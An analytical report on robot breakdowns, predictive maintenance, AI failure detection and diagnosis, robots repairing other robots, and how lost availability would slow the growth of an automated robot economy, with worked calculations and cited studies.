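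Software compares these measurements with a baseline, usually the same robot's earlier behaviour. Marty Linn, General Motors' principal engineer for robotics, says in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Zero Downtime* that a robot may repeat a movement a thousand times a day. Comparing many days of data can therefore reveal changes too subtle for the robot's controller to detect. Each robot sends only about 1.5 megabytes a day.

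The next step is to estimate the remaining life. Suppose a joint normally draws 10 amps during a certain movement, now draws 10.6, and draws 0.06 more each day. If similar joints have failed at about 12 amps, this one has (12 − 10.6) / 0.06, or about 23 days left. But the estimate is sensitive to the trend. At 0.04 amps a day the joint would last 35 days, and at 0.08 about 17.

That range matters because factories need time to act. Jason Tsai of FANUC America told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that car makers need at least three weeks' notice.

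General-purpose robots will be harder to monitor in this way. A welding arm repeats the same movement with the same load, so a rise in current probably means wear. A humanoid whose loads keep changing needs software to separate the effect of wear from that of the load. The robot could make a few standard movements with empty hands every day, though this would not reveal faults that appear only under load.

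### What the makers report

General Motors and FANUC began the best-documented programme, Zero Down Time, in 2014. They tried it first at GM's 800-robot plant in Lake Orion, Michigan, according to Fortune (2016). By early 2017, GM had connected roughly 8,000 of its 30,000 robots. Linn, a GM manager, said the programme had avoided more than 50 unplanned stops, which might each have lasted six to eight hours. Another GM manager said it had avoided 100 potential failures in two years, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Cuts Down Time with 7,500 Connected Robots* (2017). The two managers may have counted different things. GM also began ordering some parts when it detected wear instead of keeping them in stock.

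FANUC's own figures cover more customers. FANUC America's *Robot LINKi Zero Down Time (ZDT) Available on all FANUC Robots* estimated that the service, launched in 2015, had prevented over 1,300 hours of interruptions by the time it covered more than 16,000 robots. By December 2025, it covered over 35,000 robots and had prevented over 2,000 stops, according to FANUC America's *ZDT (Zero Down Time)*.

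These figures come from the seller and its development partner, and neither reports how many failures the system missed. If the number of connected robots grew steadily, they had worked for about 200,000 robot-years by the end of 2025, so the system prevented about one stop per 100 robot-years. By FANUC's MTBF specifications, 100 arms would have 9 to 22 failures in a year of continuous running, or about half as many if they ran half the time. The system would then have prevented roughly 5% to 25% of failures. The true share would be smaller because arms fail more often in practice than the specifications suggest, but it could be larger if FANUC counted only the clearest cases of prevented stops.

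Even a small share can be worth a lot of money when one arm stops a whole line. FANUC valued the 1,300 hours at more than $40 million, or about $500 a minute. A manufacturer in Michigan Public's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) puts the cost of a stopped assembly line at $300 to $500 a minute.

ABB has collected data on its robots since 2002. Its condition-based maintenance records torque, acceleration and the share of time each joint spends moving, then compares each robot with thousands of others, which ABB's *Boosting robot uptime and efficiency by preventing unexpected failures* calls a "global benchmark". ABB says fewer than 5% of the robots usually need action, so technicians in a plant with 1,000 robots could concentrate on 50 or fewer. The analysis can also identify a badly written program that overloads a joint and would soon wear out a replacement part too.

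ABB advertises up to 25% fewer incidents and a 60% faster response for robots on its connected services. The first figure is a best case, and ABB does not give the number of stops avoided.

Other equipment causes most stops in a robot cell, so monitoring the arm misses them. GM now also has sensors on the conveyors that carry vehicles through its plants. *How smarter AI tools help build better vehicles* (Foss and Reyes Hernandez, 2026) reports that the company uses vibration, current and other data to schedule maintenance, but gives no figure for how many stops this has prevented.

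### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be very accurate and still send mostly healthy robots to repair. Suppose it catches 95% of the robots that are about to fail and wrongly flags 1% of healthy robots each day. If p is the chance that a robot fails on a given day, the share of alarms that are real is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

For 10,000 robots that run continuously, the results depend heavily on how often the robots fail:

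| MTBF in hours | Failures caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 228 | 98 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 23 | 100 | 19% |
| 40,000 | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

As robots become more reliable, a larger share of alarms will be false. Each healthy robot would also go for inspection three or four times a year.

Whether the false alarms matter depends on how long each inspection takes. If each one takes a robot out of service for four hours, the fleet loses about 400 robot-hours a day to false alarms. In the earlier example, a warning saves 26.5 hours per failure. With an MTBF of 10,000 hours, the detector saves about 600 robot-hours a day and is worth using. If the MTBF is 40,000 hours, it saves only about 150, which is less than the fleet loses to false alarms.

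A second test can screen out most false alarms. Suppose it also catches 95% of real faults, wrongly flags 5% of healthy robots, and makes its errors independently of the first. With an MTBF of 10,000 hours, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 19% to 81%. FANUC's alerts include recommended steps for confirming the fault before correcting it. If a robot can run the second test by itself in a few minutes, false alarms cause little downtime.

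### Noticing that a task has failed

A robot with no worn parts can still fail a task, for example by closing its gripper beside a bowl and missing it. In a factory without people, software has to detect such failures. Researchers are developing this software for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector that uses such a model's internal activity to estimate how likely the task is to fail.

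*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two warning signs: internal activity unlike anything in the training data, and a plan that keeps changing from one moment to the next. The researchers tested the method with two models on six real-robot tasks, with roughly 80 runs of each. It scored between 0.63 and 1.00 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a detector can catch every failure without a false alarm. The method added only 1–2% to the computing time. It can miss failures in which the robot confidently does the wrong thing, such as ignoring an instruction.

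Ahmed, Nag and colleagues also try to explain the failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) separates a model's internal activity into features that match concepts such as "gripper near bowl" and "gripper about to close". If the second is active without the first, the model is about to close the gripper too early. In one of the three models tested, these features detected failures about as well as the full internal activity did, with half the false alarms. They report that changes in the features also helped to detect and explain failures on a physical robot.

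*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports another test on a real arm, using a cup of an unfamiliar colour. The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed and on successful attempts, was 82.5% over 50 attempts. If it flagged 17.5% of successful attempts as failures, a robot working at the pace of AGIBOT's tablet line would stop for a false alarm about every two minutes. Combining several detectors catches more kinds of failure but can raise false alarms further, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

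Checking afterwards whether a robot has succeeded at a task is also difficult. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 AI models could judge success from recordings of 2,197 attempts, mostly by real robots. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing gives 50%. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on close contact, such as pushing a peg fully into a hole. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success.

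This is a serious weakness for robots that build robots, because a part that is not quite seated can cause a failure much later. But the test used only images, and the best model was Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025. A newer model or a force sensor in the wrist might do much better. Cropping the images to the relevant area raised the best model's average by 2.3 percentage points.

### AI that looks for the cause

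Once software has detected a failure, an AI agent can search the robot's records for the cause. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* on 12 past incidents involving the software of Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An investigation may start with several gigabytes of recordings and a brief report such as "the truck stopped", and the reported time can be minutes after the failure.

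In their system, ordinary programs first pick out the relevant signals. Several AI agents then investigate separately, using different methods, and the system ranks an explanation higher if more than one agent reaches it. Only one agent sees what the person reporting the fault thinks caused it, because a wrong guess could mislead all the agents if they all saw it. The system put the faulty file in its top three suggestions in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent. The median cost was $8.69 per incident, about as much as the manufacturer in Michigan Public's report loses when its line stops for one or two seconds.

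Finding the right file was easier for the system than explaining the failure. One expert accepted one of its top three explanations in nine cases, but another did so in only four, so engineers would still have to check the explanations. Both experts found that the system's timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight cases.

Simulated robots allow a stricter test, since the researcher knows every fault. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, which had to take measurements and then choose the cause from a list without seeing the robot's code. It was right in 32 of 44 cases with one fault but only 10 of 50 with two. When it could use a simulator to see what each possible cause would produce, it was right every time. An accurate simulator of each robot could therefore make diagnosis much easier, though it would have to reproduce worn gears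 and loose cables as well as software faults.

With access to the code, Opus produced a repair that passed every test in 49 of the 50 two-fault cases, but only 17 of those repairs removed both faults. One fault it left was a missing speed limit, which did no harm until another fault made the robot turn too slowly. Many of the remaining faults were settings whose correct values were not in the documentation, so Opus had not necessarily overlooked them. Still, a robot can pass its tests after a repair and return to work with a hidden fault.

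A robot that loses its network connection would have to diagnose itself with a smaller model that runs locally. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) tested models on an underwater robot whose centre of gravity had shifted. GPT-5.5 included this cause among its top three suggestions in 85–90% of trials, while the best of the smaller local models did so in 60–78%.

Records from an underwater research robot, Sentry, show why self-diagnosis has to happen during the job. Thierauf and Scheutz (2026), in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, studied 445 of its dives. Something went wrong on 43% of the dives, but only 5.4% ended early. Hardware, software, the surroundings and human error each caused a substantial share of the problems. Most faults were intermittent, and written reports were rarely enough to establish the cause afterwards.

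Thierauf and Scheutz argue that robots should work out which conditions trigger a fault and plan around them. On one dive, a methane sensor created so much drag that Sentry wandered off course above 0.6 metres a second. Its operators worked around this without a new part by limiting its speed on later dives. A robot that could link the problem to its speed could have slowed down on the same dive. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, Thierauf, Law and colleagues demonstrated a robot that can assess its own performance, report failures to people and resolve some of them.

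### How much downtime diagnosis can remove

For broken parts, the answer depends mainly on the share of failures that give enough warning to get a part. If the others benefit only from faster diagnosis, the example with the one-day wait gives these results:

| Failures with enough warning | Average hours out of service | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 6% |
| 10% | 26.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 16.3 | 47% |
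| 80% | 8.9 | 71% |

FANUC's figures suggest that the share is now nearer 10% than 50%, although better sensors and AI could raise it.

Self-diagnosis can also shorten brief stops that nobody predicted. The average stop in Sickler's figures lasts 12 minutes. If noticing the stop and finding its cause take 4 of those minutes, eliminating them would raise a cell's availability from 88% to 92% and remove almost a third of its downtime. Somebody or something would still have to free the jammed part in the remaining 8 minutes.

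Many failures give no useful warning. A robot can hit an object left in its path, a circuit board can fail suddenly, and a software update can stop a machine that was working normally. Monitoring works best for reducers, bearings and motors, which wear gradually. Even for these parts, software needs records of earlier failures to distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones, and a new design in a fast-growing fleet may have no worn-out examples to provide them.

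## Whether robots can repair robots

A warning that a reducer is wearing out helps only if somebody replaces it. People still do almost all repair work, so the number of technicians per robot roughly indicates how much labour a fleet would have to supply to repair itself.

### Who repairs robots now

Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, has about a thousand robots and more than 160 robotics technicians, according to *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a blog post that reproduces New York Times reporting. That would be one technician for every six robots. But Fortune (2024) reported "thousands of mobile robots" in the building's storage system alone. If there were 3,000 robots, there would be one technician for every 19. The technicians also look after other machines. Amazon's *Senior Mechatronics & Robotics Technician*, an advertisement for one of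 these jobs, lists installing and repairing packaging and distribution equipment in general.

If each technician works 2,000 hours a year, the warehouse uses about 110–320 hours of technician time per robot each year. That is 2–5% of the running time of a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year. If robots could do this work as quickly as people, a fleet would need to assign only a few per cent of its robots to it.

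Robotaxis need more staff. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that Waymo has over 3,800 cars in 14 cities and about 70 workers at each depot. With one depot per city, that would be about 980 people, or about one for every four cars. More depots would mean fewer cars per person. But many of these workers do jobs other than repair. Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off* describes a depot that also charges and cleans the cars, and factory robots would not need cleaning after passengers.

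The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, forecasts a lower figure of about 190 workers per 1,000 self-driving cars. Burleigh (2026), in *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*, explains that this ratio is per 1,000 cars deployed each year and counts the people who build them. The group forecasts 114,000 new jobs for 9 million cars deployed over 15 years. If all those cars were still on the road at the end, there would be only about 13 workers per 1,000 cars, far fewer than Waymo seems to employ now.

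Industrial arms need little repair by comparison. One that failed every 5,200 hours, like the worst of the Malaysian paint robots, would break down 1.7 times a year. If each repair took eight hours of labour and a yearly service took another eight, one technician could look after about 90 such arms. The cells around them need much more attention, with at least one attendant for every eight cells on Sickler's figures. Plants may also rely on outside staff for some repairs. At the car-parts maker GKN Sinter Metals' plant in Salem, Indiana, the robot supplier, Yaskawa Motoman, does most of the maintenance and repair.

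In an exchange with Cotra about night shifts in Taiwan, Lee guesses that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and still need people because machines sometimes break. If he is right, repair will be one of the last jobs people keep, even in the most automated factories.

### How much repair a fleet can afford

Suppose each failure takes h robot-hours of repair labour, and robots that do repairs fail as often as the others. For every MTBF hours of work, the fleet then has to do h hours of repairs, so the share of its working hours spent on repair is

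h / MTBF

With 10 hours of labour per failure, the results are:

| MTBF in hours | Share of working hours spent on repair |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 24 | 42% |
| 168 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 5,200 | 0.2% |

At a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 10 hours, the fleet spends all its working time on repairs. Below that, broken robots pile up even if every working robot is repairing another. The early field robots, with an MTBF of 24 hours, would have spent almost half their working time on repairs, while robots that fail once a week would spend only 6%.

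Spare parts take work too. If making a part takes m robot-hours along the whole supply chain, the share becomes (h + m) / MTBF. A $500 elbow motor costs as much as Binder's robot earns in about 17 hours. Taking that as m, if Lee's robot needs a new motor every week and fitting it takes four hours, the total is 21 hours out of 168, or 12%. If one repair in four failed and had to be done again, h would rise by a third.

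So even a fairly unreliable fleet could spare enough labour to repair itself. The amount of labour needed is a much smaller problem than whether robots can do the repairs at all.

### How waiting times grow

A broken robot may also have to wait for a free repairer. If robots break down at random and repair times vary randomly around an average of h, the average wait for a single repairer who is busy for a share u of the time is

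wait = h × u / (1 − u)

The wait grows slowly at first and then very quickly. Crews that share the work do much better, as these results for four-hour repairs show:

| Share of time repairers are busy | Average wait, one repairer | Average wait, crew of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | Almost none |
| 90% | 36 hours | 25 minutes |
| 95% | 76 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 396 hours | 9 hours |

At a large factory, 40 repairers can be busy 90% of the time and still start most repairs promptly, but at a remote mine with one equally busy repairer, each broken robot waits a day and a half. Lee's point that much physical work happens in scattered places therefore applies to robotic repairers as well as human ones.

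A mixture of quick and slow repairs makes the queue longer. The Robot Report describes many stops that take 10 minutes or less to fix, and far fewer that take between one and almost three hours. If nine repairs in ten took 10 minutes and the tenth took three hours, a single repairer's queue would be more than twice as long as the formula gives, because short jobs would wait behind long ones. A second repairer who handled only short jobs would prevent most of those delays.

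Robots that can do both production and repair have an advantage over a fixed crew of technicians. Suppose a power surge damages 2,400 robots in a fleet of 10,000, and each takes four hours to repair. A crew of 40 would need ten days, even if nothing else broke. If 1,000 of the undamaged robots switched to repair work, they could finish in about ten hours, provided they had enough tools and parts.

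### What robots have repaired so far

In May 2014, Dextre, a two-armed robot on the International Space Station, replaced two cameras on the station's own robotic equipment. The Canadian Space Agency (2014) called this the first robotic self-repair in space. One camera, mounted on a mast, had failed two years earlier, and astronauts had removed it during a spacewalk. Dextre moved a camera with a hazy view from the station's large arm, Canadarm2, to the mast, then fitted a new one to the arm.

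People did much of the work. Controllers on the ground operated the robot, and the crew mounted the new camera on a carrier and sent it out through an airlock, according to Tech Briefs' *International Space Station Robotics*. The job took a few days, Universe Today reported at the time. For a repair in 2011, several teams of engineers in Houston and Quebec supported Dextre's controllers in Houston, according to the Canadian Space Agency (2011). Dextre is good evidence that a robot can physically exchange parts on another machine, but it doesn't show that a robot can do so without people.

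Researchers on Earth have tried to automate more of the process. In *Towards a team of robots with reconfiguration and repair capabilities* (Bererton and Khosla, 2001), a robot replaced modules on a similar robot, but a person controlled it remotely. In *A Robot Capable of Autonomous Robotic Team Repair* (Davis, Sevimli and colleagues, 2016), small wheeled robots did the main steps of a repair by themselves. Each robot was made of modules, such as wheels, a battery or a camera, screwed to a central hub.

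The repairing robot looked for coloured markers on the broken robot, then circled it and read the barcode on each module until it found the faulty module. It pushed in an alignment pin, unscrewed the module and backed away with it. To fit a replacement, it looked for a gap with no barcode, pushed the new module in and turned the screw until its motor stalled.

The robot repeatedly succeeded in removing modules, but inserting them was not always reliable, because it had to line up a module it was carrying. The researchers left out diagnosis and gave the robot the barcode to look for in advance. They had designed every module for this kind of exchange, with tapered pins that should tolerate an error of about 2.5 millimetres.

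Machine learning has since made robots less dependent on such preparation. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a pair of cheap robot arms to replace a finger on another robot's gripper. The arms had to pull the old finger out of its slot, pick up the new one, turn it the right way round and insert it with millimetre accuracy. Using cameras but no force sensors, they succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, each limited to 80 seconds. New Atlas reported this under the title *AI-powered robots can now autonomously repair other bots*.

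People had demonstrated the task 5,247 times by remote control. The arms sometimes failed when a finger lay in a position rare in the demonstrations, such as upside down. If each failure were harmless and independent of the last, at least one of three attempts would succeed 98% of the time, but with an upside-down finger all three would probably fail. On a related task, the arms pushed all three plastic gears onto a socket in only 40% of trials. These results are two years old, and the 96 robots that packed phones have since shown that further training on a single task can remove most failures.

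A robot can also do simple maintenance on itself. Researchers at the University of Tokyo taught a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, to tighten its own screws (Ackerman 2019, *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves*). They gave it design data for its own body, so it didn't have to work out where the screws were. Engineers can make maintenance easier by designing parts to come off. Some humanoids, such as UBTECH's Walker S2, can change their own batteries, and Boston Dynamics designed its Atlas humanoid so that technicians can replace a limb quickly.

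None of these robots replaced a joint motor or a gearbox. To change Lee's elbow motor, a robot might have to support the forearm, remove covers and bolts, disconnect cables without damaging them, and then do everything in reverse. Robots can do some of these steps separately. But a robot that succeeds at each of ten steps 98% of the time completes all ten only 82% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

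### Repairing a part or replacing it

Fleet operators can avoid some difficult repairs by replacing larger pieces, or even the whole robot. Binder's $30,000 robot costs as much as it earns in 1,000 working hours, so if it failed every 168 hours and nobody could repair it, replacements would cost six times what the robots earned. Replacing only the motor would cost 12% of earnings. Scrapping the whole robot makes more sense for old models, such as the Figure 02 robots that Figure melted down.

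*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) proposes building robots from many copies of one simple module, so that a robot can replace its own broken modules. Each module is a bar about 28 centimetres long, with its own battery and a magnetic connector at both ends. Six bars form a pyramid, which uses a seventh as a walking stick. The pyramid could shed a dead bar and attach another nearby. But a person at a keyboard controlled the bars in every physical experiment, either directly or by starting a prepared sequence of movements. Joints where more than four bars meet also tend to come apart, which limits how large such robots can grow.

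Another approach is to leave broken modules in place. Adding modules normally gives a robot more parts that can fail, but IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* (2026) features a modular robot that becomes more reliable as modules are added. This only delays repairs, since broken modules still accumulate.

Between these extremes, robots could swap a whole forearm or leg on the spot and send the broken one to a central workshop. A fleet of 10,000 robots with an MTBF of 1,000 hours has about ten failures an hour. If a swap took 10 minutes instead of the four hours a full repair takes, two repairers could keep up on site, instead of at least 40. The workshop would still have to do the longer repairs, but it could use special fixtures and test benches, and a large crew there would keep the queue short.

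Replacing broken modules requires a stock of spares. If each broken module spent a week in transit and repair, 1,680 would be away at any time. If each cost a tenth as much as a robot, together they would cost as much as 168 robots, or 1.7% of the fleet. That is a small expense in a growing economy like Binder's.

Modules also need connectors, which can fail. Agility and Figure both had trouble with cables and boards inside moving limbs, and a detachable limb needs more connections. Davis and colleagues reduced the electrical signals between each module and the hub from 20 to 4, partly to make repairs more dependable.

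How much repair helps also depends on how often robots fail. Bererton and Khosla (2002), in *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, modelled teams whose members can repair one another and found cases in which this ability was unlikely to help. Stancliff and colleagues object that the model ignores the effects on the repairing robot, which has to stop its own work and may break down during the repair. They counted three hours of wear on the repairer for each repair and still found that repair became more valuable as reliability fell. When they halved the time to failure of every part, teams whose robots could repair each other lost less than teams with spare robots.

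Engineers have tried for decades to build factories that could eventually reproduce themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a Japanese government study from the 1970s that planned a factory run by 10 people instead of about 750. Its goals included self-diagnosis and self-reproduction. FANUC's first robot-making factory opened in 1981, but it failed economically and eventually closed. In its 1998 successor, a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a camera and six force sensors to correct errors in the parts' positions.

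Robots have been assembling robots for almost three decades, but there has been less progress in getting them to do repairs. Assembly is easier to automate because new parts arrive undamaged and in known positions. Replacing a whole broken module makes a repair more like assembly, which is a strong reason for robot factories to prefer it. But fixing the broken modules afterwards would involve wiring and installing sensors, and Freitas and Merkle noted that people still did most of that work in 2004. A factory could scrap the modules instead if it made all the parts for new ones. However, the system in NASA's 1980 study would still have imported some bearings, sensors and chips, and scrapping modules would use these up faster than repairing them.

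### The repairs that robots would find hardest

Rare faults are hard for robots to repair because there are few examples to learn from. Zhao and colleagues needed 35 operators and eight months to collect 26,000 demonstrations of five tasks. At the same rate, 100 kinds of repair with 5,000 demonstrations each would take those operators about 13 years. Twenty teams of that size could finish in eight months, so a large company could afford to train robots for common repairs. But it could not collect thousands of examples of a fault that occurs once a year. To repair such a fault, a robot would need to work out what to do from general knowledge, as a good technician does.

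Damage can also complicate a repair that a robot can normally do. A screw may have a worn head or be stuck with rust, or a collision may have bent the bracket that holds a motor. The PR2's design data would then no longer match its body, and the barcode robot could not unscrew a module whose thread had jammed. A technician might drill out the screw or cut off the bracket. Workshops could give robots the tools for this, but each such repair is different, and a mistake can ruin a working part.

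A repaired robot has to be calibrated because a new motor or sensor may sit at a slightly different angle from the old one. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), engineers have had well-defined procedures to calibrate rigid machines for decades. A robot could follow many of these without help. Soft robots, which are made of flexible materials, are harder to calibrate because mending the material usually changes how it bends and stretches. The paper's method treats a repair the same way as damage and lets a flexible wrist adapt to either, with less computation than many traditional calibration procedures. Methods like this could make it less important for a repair to restore a robot exactly.

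Repair equipment also breaks. If a remote site has a single repair robot with an MTBF of 1,000 hours, it will fail after about six weeks on average, with nothing there to fix it. If the site has two that can repair each other in four hours, and their failures are independent, both will be broken at the same time only about once in 14 years. But they may share a charger, a set of tools or a calibration fixture, and if one of those fails, neither robot can finish a repair.

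People could do the repairs that robots cannot. The earlier limit for a million human repairers was 9.6 million robots, each failing weekly. If robots did 90% of the repairs, that limit would rise to 96 million, and at 99% it would rise to 960 million. However, the remaining repairs would be the hard ones. If they took 20 hours each instead of four, the limits would fall to 19 million and 190 million. Some of the repairers could work remotely, as Dextre's controllers did, so a mine in Chile might need a capable robot on site more than a technician.

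## How much lost availability lengthens the doubling time

Even with spares, early warnings and robotic repair, a fleet loses some of the time it could spend building more robots. How much this slows growth depends mainly on whether availability stays the same as the fleet gets larger. If it does, the number of robots still grows exponentially, but more slowly. If availability falls because there are too few people to do the repairs, growth can slow to the rate at which the number of repairers grows.

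### A growth rate that includes breakdowns

Suppose each robot would build b new robots a year if it never broke down. If A is availability and d is the share of robots that owners scrap each year, the stock grows at the rate

g = A × b − d

and doubles every 0.69/g years. A "robot" here means a robot together with its share of the factories, machines and power plants that have to grow with it.

With b = 0.8 and d = 0.1, a fleet that never broke down would double in about a year, close to the estimates from Forethought and Binder. These are the results for several levels of availability, most of them from earlier examples:

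| Robots | Availability | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst Malaysian paint robot | 99.4% | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Invented fleet | 95% | 0.66 | 1.05 years |
| Average cell in Sickler's figures | 88% | 0.60 | 1.15 years |
| South African welding cell | 70% | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Rescue and military robots, 2004 | 54% | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Lee's robot with the bad elbow | 50% | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
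| Ten average cells in a line without buffers | 42% | 0.24 | 2.9 years |
| Break-even point | 12.5% | 0 | Never |

None of these robots comes close to the break-even point. A robot that failed after every week of work would reach it only if each failure put it out of service for seven weeks.

The same loss of availability lengthens the doubling time more when availability is already low, because replacing scrapped robots then takes up a larger share of what the fleet builds. A fall from 100% to 95% adds about three weeks to the doubling time, while a fall from 50% to 45% adds more than four months.

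Small differences in the doubling time also lead to large differences in fleet size over time. After ten years, the fleet with 95% availability would be about 735 times its original size, and the one with 50% only 20 times. The first would take 10.5 years to grow a thousandfold and the second 23, so downtime that roughly doubles the doubling time can delay a very large robot economy by more than a decade.

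The formula probably overstates the effect of broken robots, because it assumes that the buildings and machines around them sit idle too, even when a cheap spare robot could take over.

### What longer operating hours do to Binder's estimate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow at four levels of operating hours. One set of results treats labour as free, and the other includes the cost of robots and computing:

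| Operating level | Growth rate, free labour | Doubling time | Growth rate, with robots and computing | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Full production: no idle machines during present shifts | 0.77 | 0.90 years | 0.72 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency: day and night, with realistic downtime | 0.85 | 0.82 years | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| 168 hours a week, with no downtime | 1.38 | 0.50 years | 1.26 | 0.55 years |

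Binder revised the robot and computing figures on 9 May 2026 to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates. The free-labour results leave out both sectors, so the change should affect only the two columns on the right.

Running time matters more in these results than the price of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much but every plant ran 168 hours a week, the economy would grow at 0.69 a year, compared with 0.56 with cheap robots at present hours.

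Binder's calculation resembles the simple growth model in that longer hours raise each machine's output while the yearly rate of wear stays the same. The formula fits the free-labour results well if wear is about 8% a year, and plants at the emergency level then produce about 64% of the theoretical maximum. By this rough estimate, the lost output lengthens the doubling time from 0.50 to 0.82 years, an increase of just under four months.

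Binder expects weekly operating hours in a robot economy to fall between the emergency level and the full 168. Robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, and engineers could design factories to run continuously, but factories would still have some stops for cooling, worn tools and maintenance.

The emergency level is an estimate from a survey of roughly 7,500 American plants, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*. Plants report what they produce now and what they could produce at full capacity and in a national emergency. The bureau accepts careful estimates when a plant has no exact records. Few plants are likely to have tested how they would run around the clock for years, let alone without staff.

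The survey also leaves out mines and building sites, for which Binder uses other data. Construction work averages 40 hours a week, so running sites around the clock would more than quadruple the hours. Robots would work those hours in conditions that have made mobile robots unreliable.

A robot economy could therefore fall below the emergency level. If removing people from the plants cut output by another fifth, the free-labour growth rate would fall from 0.85 to about 0.66, and the doubling time would rise to about 1.04 years. If it cut output by half, the doubling time would be about 1.8 years.

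The figures in the table assume that machines don't wear out sooner when they run longer, though they may. Binder finds that if wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at the emergency level and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week. The doubling times would rise by only about nine days and two weeks, respectively.

The truth probably lies between these assumptions. Buildings and pipelines deteriorate even when idle, while equipment with moving parts wears roughly in proportion to use. If robots wore out only with use, downtime would slow doubling less, because a robot would not age while waiting for a part. In the simple model, a fleet with 50% availability would then double in 2.0 years instead of 2.3.

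Other delays can slow growth as much as considerable downtime. Binder estimates that if factories took two years to build, growth at the emergency level would fall from 0.79 to 0.60 a year, because materials stand unused during construction. By the same rough formula, losing a little over a fifth of working time would have the same effect. If mining and energy are more expensive, and there is a delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures, growth is 0.59 a year at the emergency level and 0.95 at 168 hours a week. Allowing for some consumption lowers these rates to 0.32 and 0.57, so the economy would double in 2.2 years at the emergency level and 1.2 years at 168 hours a week.

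### Correcting the payback time

Downtime is easier to add to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for Forethought. Their $100,000 robot earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. If breakdowns take away a fifth of those earnings, it earns $192,000, and the payback time is

5 / 0.80 = 6.25 months

This correction may not be necessary, because their estimate implies only about 6,000 hours of work a year, and a robot with 80% availability could work about 7,000. The correction applies only if the 6,000 hours are scheduled hours that include time lost to breakdowns.

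Davidson and Hadshar's final estimate of the doubling time is about a year, and dividing that by 0.80 gives 15 months. The true increase should be somewhat smaller because slower growth makes each robot cheaper to produce. They put the factory cost per robot at ten times its usual level for a one-year doubling time, and it would fall to eight times the usual level for 15 months.

Yearly costs that continue while a robot is broken have the opposite effect. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation on a $100,000 robot. If their 200% return is net of those costs, the robot brings in $225,000 a year. At 80% availability it would bring in $180,000, leaving a return of 155% if the costs stayed the same. Payback would take 7.7 months instead of six, an increase of 29% rather than 25%.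 Frequent repairs would also raise maintenance costs.

### When repairs need people

We have so far assumed that availability stays constant as the fleet grows. This requires repair labour to grow as fast as the fleet, which is difficult if only people can do repairs.

Suppose one technician can keep 50 robots working. That is more than Amazon's technicians in Shreveport seem to manage, but fewer than one person could probably maintain if the robots were bolted-down arms. Ten million robots would then need 200,000 technicians, and each doubling of the fleet would double that number:

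| Doublings | Robots | Technicians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 200,000 |
| 1 | 20 million | 400,000 |
| 3 | 80 million | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 320 million | 6.4 million |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | 25.6 million |
| 10 | 10.2 billion | 205 million |

If the number of technicians stayed at 200,000, only ten million robots could work at any time. Those robots would still build eight million new ones a year at the rate assumed earlier, but the number of broken robots would grow. The fleet would stop growing at 80 million robots, when scrapping matched production, and 70 million of them would be waiting for repair. Owners would presumably stop building robots long before that and use the factories for something else.

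If the number of technicians rose by 20% a year, the number of working robots could double every 3.8 years. For it to double every year, each technician would have to look after about two-thirds more robots every year, reaching about 640 after five years.

More reliable robots would help. If n is the growth rate of the number of technicians and β is the growth slope from Duane's model, the fleet can eventually grow at

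g = n / (1 − β)

because each robot fails less often as the fleet gains experience. A 20% yearly increase corresponds to n = 0.18, since g measures continuous growth. With a slope of 0.4, the fleet could double every 2.3 years instead of every 3.8. With the slope of about 0.2 that the Predator's record suggests, it would take 3.0 years. The formula assumes that engineers keep removing faults and that the average repair takes no longer.

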